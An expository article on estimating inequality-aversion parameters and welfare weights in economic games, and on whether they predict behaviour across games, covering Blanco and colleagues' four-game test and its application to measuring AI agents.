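# Stability of estimated social preferences across games, in humans and AI agents

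## What a welfare weight is and what it would mean for it to be stable

Social preferences are preferences about other people's payoffs as well as one's own. Someone who gives up five dollars to make a stranger twenty dollars richer or poorer has social preferences. For about three decades economists have studied them mostly through small games, which anonymous participants play once for real money. Anonymity and a single round remove reputation and the hope of future favours as reasons for generosity. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort. Researchers now run the same games with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents.

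Economists use an agent's choices to estimate how much it cares about the other party. One convenient measure is the welfare weight, w, which is the most an agent would give up of its own payoff to raise the other party's payoff by one unit. An agent with w = 0.5 would pay up to 50 cents for the other party to get a dollar. A selfish agent has w = 0, and an agent with a negative w would give up some of its own payoff to make the other party worse off.

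Suppose a tester has estimated w in one game (the source game) and wants to predict what the agent will do in another (the destination game). The tester might be an economist testing a theory, or a company about to let a software agent negotiate on its behalf. Few people care how an agent splits twenty pounds in a laboratory for its own sake, so the estimate is useful mainly if it has carry-over, meaning that it helps to predict choices elsewhere.

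### The games

Five games come up repeatedly. Except in the trust game, the amounts below follow *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011), in which the same people played several games.

- In a dictator game one player divides a sum, say £20, between herself and a recipient who has no say. A selfish dictator keeps everything.
- In an ultimatum game a proposer offers a split of £20 and a responder accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder would take any positive offer, but many real responders turn down low ones.
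- In a public-good game two players start with £10 each and decide simultaneously how much to put into a common pot. Each pound in the pot pays 70p to both players, so a contributor loses 30p on it and the other player gains 70p. Selfish players contribute nothing and keep their £10, although they would have £14 each if both put in everything.
- In a trust game the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter increases the amount on the way, and the second player decides how much to send back. A selfish second player sends back nothing.
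- In a sequential prisoner's dilemma the first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees this before choosing. Mutual cooperation pays £14 each and mutual defection £10 each. If only one defects, the defector gets £17 and the cooperator £7.

The dictator game is the simplest of the five elicitation tasks, because the dictator doesn't have to predict what another player will do. In the other four, a choice can reflect both a player's preferences and their expectations about the other player. For example, a proposer in the ultimatum game who offers half of the £20 may care about the responder, or may just expect the responder to reject anything less.

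### From a utility function to a weight

The most widely used model is the one that Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, built around inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs whether one has less or more than the other. For two players it reads:

U = own − α · max(other − own, 0) − β · max(own − other, 0)

The envy parameter α measures how strongly a player dislikes earning less than others, and the guilt parameter β measures how strongly the player dislikes earning more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is between 0 and 1 and no greater than α, so a player dislikes earning less at least as much as earning more.

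A player cannot be ahead and behind at once, so only one of the penalties applies at a time, and collecting terms turns the formula into a weighted sum of the two payoffs:

- when ahead, U = (1 − β) · own + β · other
- when behind, U = (1 + α) · own − α · other

If a player who is ahead gives up w units to raise the other player's payoff by one unit, the first player loses (1 − β)w in utility and gains β. The welfare weight is the value of w at which the loss equals the gain, which is β/(1 − β). For a player who is behind, the same calculation gives w = −α/(1 + α).

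With β = 0.5, the weight when ahead is 1, so the player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. With β = 0.25, the weight is one third. When the player is behind, α = 4 gives w = −0.8, which means the player would spend up to 80 cents to take a dollar away from someone better off.

An inequality-averse person therefore has two welfare weights with opposite signs. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.6 would pay up to $1.50 to give a dollar to a person who has less, and up to 50 cents to take a dollar away from a person who has more. Under the model, the same preference can lead this person to give generously as a dictator and to reject a low ultimatum offer, though a tester might conclude from the two choices that the preference had changed.

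The weight can also be read as the highest price a player would pay to raise the other's payoff by £1. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma above, a second player who answers cooperation with cooperation gives up £3 (£14 instead of £17) and raises the other's payoff by £7, a price of about 43p per pound. Under the model, she should therefore cooperate if her weight when ahead exceeds 3/7, which means β above 0.3. The price is the same in the public-good game, where contributing costs a player 30p for every 70p the other receives. But a contributor does not know what the other player is doing and may end up behind, so a weight when ahead above 3/7 makes contributing possible but does not guarantee it.

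The straight-line form is an approximation. It implies that a dictator gives either nothing or half, depending on whether β is below or above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in which about 60 percent of dictators gave an amount in between. They suggest letting the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the gap. This allows for intermediate gifts, but it makes w depend on how large the gap already is.

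Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, proposed a more general form, in which the other player's payoff gets weight ρ when one is ahead and σ when one is behind, and one's own payoff gets the remainder. If the other player has misbehaved, both weights fall by θ. Fehr and Schmidt's model is the case ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0. Charness and Rabin also allow both weights to be negative, which describes a competitive person, or both to be positive, which describes someone who wants everybody to have more but cares most about whoever has least. The weights convert to w as before, giving ρ/(1 − ρ) when one is ahead and σ/(1 − σ) when one is behind, with θ first subtracted from ρ or σ if the other player has misbehaved.

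Allowing σ to be positive matters in practice. In one of Charness and Rabin's tasks, half of the participants chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. They gave up 25 so that the other person would get 350 more and end up well ahead of them. No player with a positive α would do that. The term θ crudely captures reciprocity, which means rewarding kind acts and punishing unkind ones for reasons other than how payoffs are distributed. A player with ρ = 0.4 and θ = 0.2 would normally pay up to 67 cents to give a poorer player a dollar, but only up to 25 cents if that player has behaved badly.

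Notation varies in this literature. Here α and β always have Fehr and Schmidt's meaning and sign. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) instead uses α and β for the weights on the other's payoff, so a negative α in its tables marks a dislike of being behind. Fehr and Charness do the same in their review. Some papers report β and others report the willingness to pay, and the gap between the two widens as β rises. A β of 0.25 is a willingness to pay of 0.33, and a β of 0.6 is one of 1.5.

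For a sense of typical sizes, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and arrived at a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. A person with exactly those values would have w ≈ −0.32 when behind and w ≈ 0.49 when ahead. Fehr and Charness, using a slightly different version of the same dataset, break the averages down by the kind of game:

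| Games | α | β | w when behind | w when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator games | 0.266 | 0.387 | −0.21 | 0.63 |
| Strategic games | 0.727 | 0.214 | −0.42 | 0.27 |

In strategic games, where players are more likely to see each other as opponents, the average weight when ahead is less than half of what it is in dictator games. An estimate from one kind of game may therefore not apply to the other. But the averages pool many experiments with different participants, so they don't prove that any one person's weight shifts between games.

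### What "stable" can mean

People who call social preferences stable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

Retest stability is agreement between two estimates from the same task, given to the same subject at different times. In *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) describe a Swiss study that measured 415 people twice, three years apart, and found rank correlations a little above 0.4 for both parameters. Some of the shortfall from 1 is surely noise. They advise estimating a preference from many choices with varying costs and benefits, since relying on a single choice can make a stable preference look unstable. Even a perfect retest correlation, however, would not show that the estimate predicts behavior in other games.

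Another claim is that subjects keep their ranking across games, so that whoever is most generous in the source game is also most generous in the destination game. The ranking can stay the same even if the weights change. If everyone's weight halved between a dictator game and a bargaining game, the ranking would hold, but every forecast based on the dictator weights would overestimate generosity in the bargaining game.

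The remaining two claims are about prediction. Aggregate prediction means correctly predicting the distribution of choices in a group, for instance that half will cooperate. Individual prediction means correctly predicting each member's choice. To illustrate the difference, suppose four subjects each have a weight (when ahead) from a source game, and then move second in the sequential prisoner's dilemma after the first player has cooperated. The threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43.

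| Subject | w in source game | Predicted choice | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | cooperate | defect |
| Ben | 0.6 | cooperate | defect |
| Chloe | 0.2 | defect | cooperate |
| Dev | 0.1 | defect | cooperate |

The predicted and actual cooperation rates are both 50 percent, but all four individual predictions are wrong. Real data show a smaller gap between aggregate and individual accuracy. Blanco and colleagues' estimates implied that at least 33 subjects would offer an equal split in the ultimatum game, and 29 did, but only 18 of those 29 were among the 33 predicted to do so.

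Blanco and colleagues point out that a theory that predicts every individual perfectly must also be right about the group, but it may be right about the group without predicting individual behavior at all. An imperfect model can also be useful for predicting individuals and wrong about the group. For example, it can correctly predict who is more likely to cooperate but not how many people will.

Individual prediction also needs a fair benchmark. When the first player defected in Blanco and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, 57 of 61 second players defected too. A model that forecasts defection for everyone would be right about 93 percent of these second players without using any information about anyone's preferences. Assuming pure self-interest gives the same forecast.

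Much of the early evidence was aggregate. Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β that fitted ultimatum-game results, then checked whether it was consistent with other people's behaviour in market and public-good games. They called this check "rather crude" and proposed a stricter one, in which each individual's parameters are estimated in one experiment and compared with that person's behaviour in others.

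Whether behaviour in two games counts as stable depends on which preference the tester assumes, and better data alone cannot remove this problem. Fehr and Charness illustrate it with two ultimatum games, one in which the proposer chooses the offer and one in which a random device does. A responder might reject a low offer from a person but accept the same offer from the device. If the tester assumes inequality aversion, the responder's α seems to have fallen, because the payoffs are identical. If the responder actually cares about unkind intentions, both choices follow from one stable preference. An apparent failure of carry-over may therefore mean that the subject's preference differs between the games, or that the tester fitted the wrong model.

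### Partners, outsiders and AI agents

With people, it is clear who the individual is, but with language models the natural counterpart is a particular model under particular instructions, and those instructions can change between testing and deployment. A persona is an instruction telling a language model what character or priorities to adopt, such as a hard-nosed trader or a considerate colleague. Scaffolding is everything that surrounds the model in use, such as its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys it), memory, tools, reasoning steps and fellow agents. A tester who measures a bare model and then deploys it with a persona and scaffolding has therefore changed both the individual and the game.

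Such measurements could help anticipate collusion, which is cooperation between agents that benefits them at the expense of a third party. For example, two sellers who agree to keep prices high are cooperating with each other and harming their customers. Anticipating collusion requires two welfare weights instead of a single w. The partner weight, w_p, is the weight on someone the agent is dealing with, and the outsider weight, w_o, is the weight on a third party affected by the deal. A high partner weight makes the deal more attractive and a high outsider weight makes it less so, so knowing only that an agent cares about others is not enough to predict whether it will collude.

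The two weights need not be equal, or even close. Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Why social preferences matter*, stress that people care about particular reference agents, who may be colleagues in one domain and relatives, trading partners or neighbours in another. Fehr and Schmidt likewise expect social context and closeness to shape whom people compare themselves with, but for laboratory games they assume that the comparison group is the players. A customer who takes no part in the sellers' negotiation might fall outside that group and get a weight of zero, even if the sellers give each other a high weight.

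An agent that counts everyone can still give the partner and the outsider different weights. With three parties, Fehr and Schmidt's model splits each penalty evenly between the two others. Suppose the person from before, with α = 1 and β = 0.6, now has less than the partner and more than the outsider. Their utility is 1.2 · own − 0.5 · partner + 0.3 · outsider, so w_p is about −0.42 and w_o is 0.25. If they instead had more than the partner and less than the outsider, w_p would be positive and w_o negative.

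A dictator game has only one other party, who is neither a partner in a deal nor a bystander to one. Using a dictator-game weight for w_p, w_o or both is therefore an assumption, and a tester would have to check it separately for each weight.

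## How a weight is estimated in one game and used to predict another

Suppose a subject named Ella takes part in the experiment of Blanco and colleagues, where everyone plays every game in every role and learns the results only at the end. The tester estimates α and β from two of her decisions and uses them to predict her other decisions.

### From switching points to parameters

As a responder in the ultimatum game, Ella sees every whole-pound offer from £0 to £20 and marks each one accept or reject. She rejects £5 and accepts £6, so some offer s between the two would leave her indifferent. Blanco and colleagues take the midpoint, £5.50. Rejection has a utility of 0. Acceptance gives her s and puts her behind by 20 − 2s. Indifference therefore means:

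s − α(20 − 2s) = 0, so α = s / (2(10 − s)) = 5.5/9 ≈ 0.61

An ordinary dictator game would show only whether β is above or below 0.5. Blanco and colleagues instead gave dictators 21 choices between £20 for themselves with nothing for the recipient, and an equal split of x each, with x running from £0 to £20. Ella keeps the £20 when the equal split is £11 each, and switches when it reaches £12. Taking the midpoint again:

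20 − 20β = x, so β = 1 − x/20 = 1 − 11.5/20 ≈ 0.43

Ella's weights can also be calculated directly from her two switching points, by dividing the amount she gives up by the resulting change in the other player's payoff. At £5.50 she gives up £5.50 to make the proposer lose £14.50, so her weight when behind is −5.5/14.5, or −0.38. As a dictator she gives up £8.50 so that the recipient gets £11.50, so her weight when ahead is 8.5/11.5, or 0.74. The conversion formulas for α and β give the same two numbers.

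The one-pound steps limit the accuracy of the estimates. The tester knows only that Ella's α lies between 0.50 and 0.75 and her β between 0.40 and 0.45. The steps in α get much larger as the lowest acceptable offer rises. A lowest acceptable offer of £8 gives an estimated α of 1.5, and £9 gives 2.8, although the weight when behind only changes from −0.60 to −0.74.

Some people have no switching point inside the range. Blanco and colleagues set α to 0 for anyone who accepted an offer of nothing, though such a person might like to see the proposer do well. They set it to 4.5 for anyone who rejected everything below half, which is the lowest value consistent with those choices. They dropped the 11 of their 72 participants who had no single switching point in one of the two tasks.

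### From parameters to forecasts

Suppose Ella moves second in the prisoner's dilemma and the first player has cooperated. Her β of 0.425 is above the threshold of 0.3, so she is predicted to cooperate. Cooperating is worth 14 to her, while defecting is worth only 17 − 10β = 12.75.

The public-good game has the same threshold. If Ella contributes g pounds and her partner h, she ends up with 10 + 0.7h − 0.3g and her partner with 10 + 0.7g − 0.3h, so she is ahead by h − g. While she is ahead, contributing another pound costs her 30p and shrinks her lead by £1, which is worth β to her, so she prefers to contribute it if β is above 0.3. Once she has matched her partner, another pound costs 30p and also puts her behind, so nobody with a positive α would contribute it. Ella should therefore match whatever she expects her partner to give.

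α and β don't measure what she expects her partner to do. If she thinks her partner will contribute either everything or nothing, each pound she puts in gains her β − 0.3 if the partner contributes everything and loses her α + 0.3 if the partner contributes nothing. With her parameters, she would have to be about 88 percent sure that her partner will contribute everything before she contributed anything.

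Predicting Ella's first move in the prisoner's dilemma has the same difficulty. Defecting guarantees her a utility of 10, since an inequality-averse second player will defect too. Cooperating yields 14 if the second player reciprocates and 7 − 10α, or about 0.9, if not. She should therefore cooperate only if she puts the chance of reciprocation at 70 percent or more. This threshold would be 67 percent if her α were 0.50 and 72 percent if it were 0.75. If she expects about 70 percent of people to reciprocate, the forecast depends on where between £5 and £6 her switching point lies.

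Expectations can also distort the estimate from the source game. Fehr and Schmidt originally inferred β from ultimatum offers, but in Blanco and colleagues' sample, so many responders would accept only high offers that a selfish proposer would have done best by offering half.

### Allowing for mistakes

So far Ella has been perfectly consistent. Real subjects misread screens, get bored and change their minds when two options are nearly equal, so researchers usually estimate how noisy the choices are along with the weights. The standard tool is the logit choice rule:

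P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · ΔU))

Here ΔU is the utility of cooperating minus the utility of defecting, and λ is choice precision. The subject picks at random when λ is 0 and becomes almost certain to pick the better option as λ grows. For Ella's second move, ΔU is 14 − 12.75 = 1.25, so her probability of cooperating is 78 percent if λ is 1 and 98 percent if λ is 3.

The researcher estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. If λ is 1 and β is 0.425, the rule gives each of Ella's two dictator choices on either side of her switching point a probability of 62 percent, and the pair 39 percent. If β were 0.2, the pair would have a probability below 2 percent, so 0.425 fits far better. With many choices, the same method also estimates λ, because repeated reversals are improbable when λ is high. When λ is close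 to zero, the weights cannot be estimated, so Bruhin and colleagues excluded 14 of their 174 subjects.

*Theory as data compression* (2026) evaluates social-preference models on the choices of 96 people in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and finds that adding a logit error improves the fit more than enough to justify the added complexity. For language models, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, also estimate precision together with preferences.

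However, the precision λ estimated in one game may not carry over to another. λ is measured per pound, so if all the stakes are multiplied by ten, the same λ implies almost error-free choices. Precision also varies with the task. Blanco and colleagues fitted one utility function to everyone in all their games and got an error parameter (1/λ) of 13.16, against 0.55 in Goeree and Holt's earlier analysis of seven similar bargaining games. Blanco and colleagues suspect that their own set of games was harder. Because they used one function for everyone, their error term also includes every difference between subjects. At a λ of 1/13.16, Ella's chance of cooperating would be 52 percent, and knowing her β would hardly help predict her choice.

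A modeler must also choose where to put the randomness, and *The econometric modeling of social Preferences* (Conte and Moffatt, 2010) describes three possibilities. The noise may be in how a person values each option, as in the logit rule. It may be in her action, if she works out the best choice and then misses it slightly. Or the weight itself may vary from one decision to the next. Inconsistent choices are unstable preferences under the third assumption, but under the first two they are mistakes made by someone whose preferences stayed the same.

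The choice of specification can change the results a great deal. Conte and Moffatt fitted five specifications to data from one Norwegian fairness experiment and estimated the share of "libertarians", people who think that each person should keep what they produced. The estimates ranged from 2 to 34 percent. To choose between the specifications, they simulated 10,000 datasets from each and checked whether the simulated data reproduced the large numbers of people who took exactly half or everything. Two specifications passed this check, with libertarian shares of 21 and 34 percent.

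### Borrowing information from other subjects

When each person makes only a few noisy choices, estimating their weights separately gives erratic results. Using the same weights for everyone gives steadier results but ignores the differences between people, which are needed to predict individual choices. Researchers therefore often use an approach between these two.

A finite mixture model assumes that the population consists of a few preference types, each with its own weights and precision. It estimates the types and their population shares together, then calculates each subject's probability of belonging to each type. Suppose 40 percent of people are strongly altruistic and 60 percent moderately so, and Ella's choices are nine times as probable under the strongly altruistic weights as under the moderate ones. Her probability of being strongly altruistic is then 0.4 × 9 / (0.4 × 9 + 0.6),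 or 86 percent. The tester would normally forecast her behaviour from that type's weights. Bruhin and colleagues' version with three types needs 12 preference parameters for 160 people, where separate estimates need 640. The tester still has to choose the number of types. With too few, the model misses small groups, and with too many, it splits one real group into two that don't reappear in the next session.

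A hierarchical model instead treats each person's weight as a draw from a continuous distribution, and pulls each individual estimate towards the group average. The noisier someone's choices, the stronger the pull. If half of the variation in estimated β is noise and the group average is 0.40, a raw estimate of 0.16 becomes 0.28. Conte and Moffatt combine the two approaches by letting selfishness vary continuously within each type.

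### Which payoffs separate which motives

Using other people's data to estimate one person's weight doesn't help if the choices could not have revealed the motive. Someone may want equal payoffs, want a large total, or care most about whoever has least. The table shows which option each motive favours when nothing else matters, and lists the chooser's own payoff first.

| Options | Equality | Total payoff | Payoff of the worse-off |
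|---|---|---|---|
| 10–4 or 9–8 | 9–8 | 9–8 | 9–8 |
| 10–4 or 8–5 | 8–5 | 10–4 | 8–5 |
| 10–18 or 9–12 | 9–12 | 10–18 | 10–18 |
| 10–12 or 10–18 | 10–12 | 10–18 | indifferent |

A tester who offers only choices like the one in the top row will find plenty of generosity but learn nothing about its source. To learn the source, the tester has to vary how much the chooser gives up for each unit the other player gains, sometimes making it more than one unit. The chooser also has to have less than the other player in some choices and more in others.

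In Bruhin and colleagues' elicitation task, each subject made 39 allocation choices in three groups of 13. In one group the subject was always ahead, in another she was always behind, and in the third one option put her ahead and the other behind. Within each group, the choices varied in how many points she had to give up to change the other player's payoff. To measure reciprocity, they presented the same choices again after a kind or unkind move by the other player. In one example, the other player passes up a sure 530 points, knowing that the subject will then choose between 1,050 points for herself with 270 for the other player and 690 for herself with 390 for the other player. If the subject is more generous here than when she faces the same two options with no history, the difference cannot be due to the payoffs.

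Even a design this thorough cannot fully separate the three motives if there are only two players, because in a linear model any mixture of them reduces to one weight for when a player is ahead and one for when she is behind. Blanco and colleagues give the conversion for total payoff. A person with parameters α and β who also puts a weight γ on the sum of both payoffs makes the same choices as someone without that concern whose parameters are (α − γ)/(1 + 2γ) and (β + γ)/(1 + 2γ).

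So Ella, with α = 0.61 and β = 0.425, would make the same choices in any two-player game as Flora, with α = 1.06, β = 0.395 and γ = 0.2, but they differ when there are three players. Suppose each has less than her partner and more than an outsider, the inequality penalties are split evenly, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, and Flora's γ applies to the sum of all three payoffs. Ella would then pay up to 19p to raise the outsider's payoff by £1, and Flora would pay up to 26p. To estimate the weight a person puts on an outsider's payoff, a tester therefore needs at least some choices that involve an outsider.

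### How noise hides a stable preference

Suppose the tester has good estimates of the right motive, but the correlation between the source game and the destination game is still only 0.3. People's preferences may really differ between the two games, or the measurements may be poor.

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people. Random errors that are independent across games add to the variance of each measure but not to the covariance between them, so they shrink the correlation:

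observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3, and a perfect correlation appears as 0.5. The Swiss retest correlations suggest that reliabilities around 0.5 are not unusually low, although some of the change over those three years may be real rather than noise. Reliability may well be lower in a destination game that people play only once and that has only two options.

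Errors that average out across people leave the group mean roughly correct, so noise alone can make predictions accurate for the group but poor for individuals. Noise is especially likely to cause a wrong forecast when a person's true value is near a threshold. If Ella's true β is 0.425 and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.15, about one estimate in five will fall below the threshold of 0.3 and give the wrong forecast.

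*Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) develops a remedy based on measuring the same thing twice. Two elicitations of one weight share the true preference but not the random error, so their covariance estimates how much the true weight varies, and the researcher can use one measure to correct for the noise in the other. In the simplest case, the researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which turns the 0.3 back into 0.6. When Gillen and colleagues applied their techniques to repeated surveys of Caltech students and replicated three classic experiments, the results changed substantially.

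The correction requires the errors in the two measurements to be independent. If a subject misunderstands the task the same way twice, or remembers her first answer and repeats it, the measure looks more reliable than it is and the correction is too small. If months pass between the measurements, real changes in preferences look like noise and the correction is too large. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 61 subjects, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.51. Dividing by 0.5 stretches that to between 0.10 and just over 1, which excludes almost no positive correlation, even treating the reliabilities as known. Blanco and colleagues' subjects played each game once, so their data have no repeated measurements from which to estimate reliability.

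A corrected correlation also doesn't make it easier to predict what Ella will do, since the tester still has only her noisy estimate. More measurements would help, because averaging four independent ones with a reliability of 0.5 each raises the reliability to 0.8 and the observable correlation in the example from 0.30 to 0.38. Raising the correlation further would require a better measure of behaviour in the destination game.

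### What counts as a successful prediction

The simplest score is a rank correlation between weights in the source game and generosity in the destination game. It doesn't depend on arbitrary details such as the midpoint rule, but it ignores the level of generosity. The hit rate, the share of choices forecast correctly, takes the level into account but treats a 51 percent forecast of cooperation the same as a 99 percent one. Likelihood on unseen choices also accounts for confidence, rewarding it when the forecast is right and penalising it heavily when the forecast is wrong.

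A model should be tested on choices that were not used to estimate it, because a flexible model can fit the noise in the estimation data. Researchers usually do this with cross-validation. They split the data into parts, fit the model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. If all the parts come from the same game, this tests only whether the model predicts other choices in that game. To test whether an estimated weight carries over, researchers have to use held-out choices from a different game.

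A score has to beat several baselines. The easiest to set up is a selfish agent with w = 0, since it needs no data on anyone. Giving everyone the group's average weights is harder to beat, and comparing against it shows whether measuring individuals improved the predictions. Bruhin and colleagues add a baseline built from age, gender, income, field of study, cognitive skills and personality, which a tester could collect without running a source game.

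Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness, which places a model between a naive baseline and the best prediction anyone could make from the same inputs:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

Suppose 40 of 100 second movers cooperate. Predicting that everyone defects gives 40 errors, the model gives 30, and the best possible rule based on the same information would give 20. The model's completeness is 0.5 because it removes 10 of the 20 errors that the best rule would remove. If the best rule also gave about 30 errors, refining the utility function would be pointless, and the tester would need new information, such as what the subjects expect of each other.

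When a forecast fails in a new game, either the weight or the model may be at fault. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure that helps distinguish the two. This measure, called transfer deterioration, is the error of a model estimated on data from other games divided by the error of the same model re-estimated on data from the new game. If the ratio is large, the model can describe the new game but needs different parameters. If the ratio is near 1 and the error is still large, no weight would have made the forecast accurate.

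Andrews and colleagues tested their measures on risk preferences, using data from many groups of people who had valued lotteries. Within a group, flexible machine-learning algorithms predicted slightly better than economic models with a few parameters. Across groups, the economic models were more dependable. At the 95th percentile, the error of the best-known economic model, cumulative prospect theory, was 2.6 times the best achievable, compared with 6.4 times for a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. The algorithms did worse mainly when the lotteries changed, and almost as well as the economic models when different people valued the same lotteries. Moving from a source game to a destination game also changes the options, which is a reason to prefer a simple model with interpretable weights even if a more flexible model fits the source game better.

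## The direct test of inequality-aversion parameters across four games

In 2005, Blanco and colleagues ran the stricter test that Fehr and Schmidt had proposed in 1999, with 72 non-economists at Royal Holloway, University of London. Each participant played four games once: an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public-good game.

Participants got the instructions for a game only after everyone had finished the previous one. At the end, the experimenters drew one game at random and paid everyone for that game alone. With this payment rule and no feedback between games, participants had no reason to retaliate for an earlier game or to balance generosity in one game with selfishness in the next. In some sessions they played the ultimatum game first and the dictator game third, and in others these two games were swapped, but the order made no significant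 difference.

The participants behaved much like people who had played only one of these games. The average ultimatum offer was 40 percent of the £20, the same as in a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. After the first player cooperated, 38 percent of second movers also cooperated, compared with 38.5 percent in an earlier prisoner's dilemma of the same kind. Blanco and colleagues dropped 11 people and based their results on the remaining 61. Adding the 11 back, with the lowest or highest parameters that fitted their choices, did not change which results were significant.

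### The measured parameters

The α values at Royal Holloway were close to the distribution Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, but the β values were higher. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that 40 percent of people have a β of at least 0.5, while 56 percent of the Royal Holloway subjects did.

The data departed more seriously from Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions about how the two parameters are related. They assumed that α is never below β and that people with a high α tend to have a high β. However, 23 of the 61 subjects had an α below their β, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.03. The offers a person would reject therefore predicted almost nothing about how much that person would give up as a dictator.

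In *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools*, Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter (2015) repeated the two measurement tasks but not the forecasts for other games. Their 717 participants were students in Nottingham, students in Izmir, Turkey, and American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

| | Fehr and Schmidt's assumption | Royal Holloway | Nottingham | Izmir | Mechanical Turk |
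|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α below 0.4 | 30% | 31% | 54% | 59% | 46% |
| α of 4.5 or more | 10% | 13% | 7% | 24% | 17% |
| β below 0.235 | 30% | 29% | 21% | 16% | 20% |
| β of 0.5 or more | 40% | 56% | 54% | 73% | 61% |
| α smaller than β | 0% | 38% | 55% | 59% | 51% |

The distribution of β was similar in Nottingham, on Mechanical Turk and at Royal Holloway, while α varied much more from place to place. In all three new groups, more than half of people had an α below their β. The correlation between the parameters across the three groups together was −0.09, so the result at Royal Holloway was not due to chance in a small sample. The Izmir figures are less reliable than the others because only 45 percent of the students there had at most one switching point in each task, compared with 82 percent of participants in Nottingham and about 90 percent on Mechanical Turk.

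Beranek and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they would be with various divisions of money in imagined disputes, and estimated a second pair of parameters from the ratings. By these estimates, between 77 and 87 percent of each group disliked being behind at least as much as being ahead, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The assumption seems to describe people's feelings better than their choices. Someone who resents getting £4 out of £20 may still prefer it to nothing, and a low α in the ultimatum game may reflect only that preference.

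The two versions of β correlated at 0.28, and the two versions of α at 0.13. People who scored high on a questionnaire about guilt and shame tended to have a higher β, but not a higher α. These relationships are modest, but they give some reason to expect β to carry over better than α.

### Four forecasts

Blanco and colleagues used the model to predict four further decisions. The table compares the number of people predicted to make each choice with the number who did, and then shows how often people on each side of the model's threshold made it.

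| Choice | Forecast | Actual | Among people who should make this choice | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | at least 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 (55%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | at least 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 10 of 41 (24%) |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Defect after the first mover cooperates | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 22 of 41 (54%) |

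A proposer with a β above 0.5 should offer half whatever she expects the responder to do, but such people did so hardly more often than a coin flip would suggest. The model allows the other 26 to offer half as well, if they fear rejection, and 11 of them did. (The table's first row leaves out two people who offered more than half, which no β can explain.)

For the public-good game, the model implies that people with a β below 0.3 contribute nothing. Of the 20 such people, 13 contributed something and 10 contributed at least half of their £10. Seventeen people overall gave nothing, which was close to the forecast, but only seven of them had a β below 0.3. Among people above that threshold, contributions should rise with β and fall with α. The correlations had the predicted signs, at 0.10 and −0.18, but neither differed significantly from zero.

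To predict first moves in the prisoner's dilemma, Blanco and colleagues assumed that players knew how many second movers had a β above 0.3. Under that assumption, everyone with an α below 0.52 should cooperate. But people below this threshold cooperated at almost exactly the same rate as people above it.

The second move requires no guess about the other player's choice, and here the results reversed. People with a β below 0.3 defected more often than the rest, and β correlated with cooperation at 0.34. But the group forecast was far off, since the measured β values implied that 41 people would answer cooperation with cooperation and only 23 did.

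Even this success would have been of limited use to a tester who had to forecast each person's choice. The threshold of 0.3 gives the right forecast for 35 of the 61 people (57 percent), while forecasting defection for everyone is right for 38 (62 percent). Lowering the forecasts to match the group's actual behaviour would not help much either, because even people with a β above 0.3 defected slightly more often than not. They did cooperate more often than the others, at 46 percent against 20, so β is useful for forecasting the probability that someone will cooperate, but not for a yes-or-no forecast.

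### A pattern that the parameters missed

Blanco and colleagues checked whether people had chosen at random, since no model could have predicted random choices. They correlated all the decisions with each other, except the second move after a defection, where nearly everyone defected. Five of the 15 correlations were significant at the 1 percent level. The table shows how strongly three of the decisions correlated with the others.

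| | Ultimatum offer | Public-good contribution | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable ultimatum offer (α) | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Switching point as dictator (β) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Second move after cooperation | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | – |

In the bottom row, a single yes-or-no choice, whether to repay a stranger's cooperation, was more closely related to offers, contributions and first moves than β was, even though the task for β consisted of 21 choices. Inequality aversion can explain some of the links in that row, since a high β favours repaying cooperation, offering half and contributing. It does not easily explain the link between the first and second moves, where the model would, if anything, predict a negative correlation. The correlation of 0.40 in the top row neither supports nor contradicts the model.

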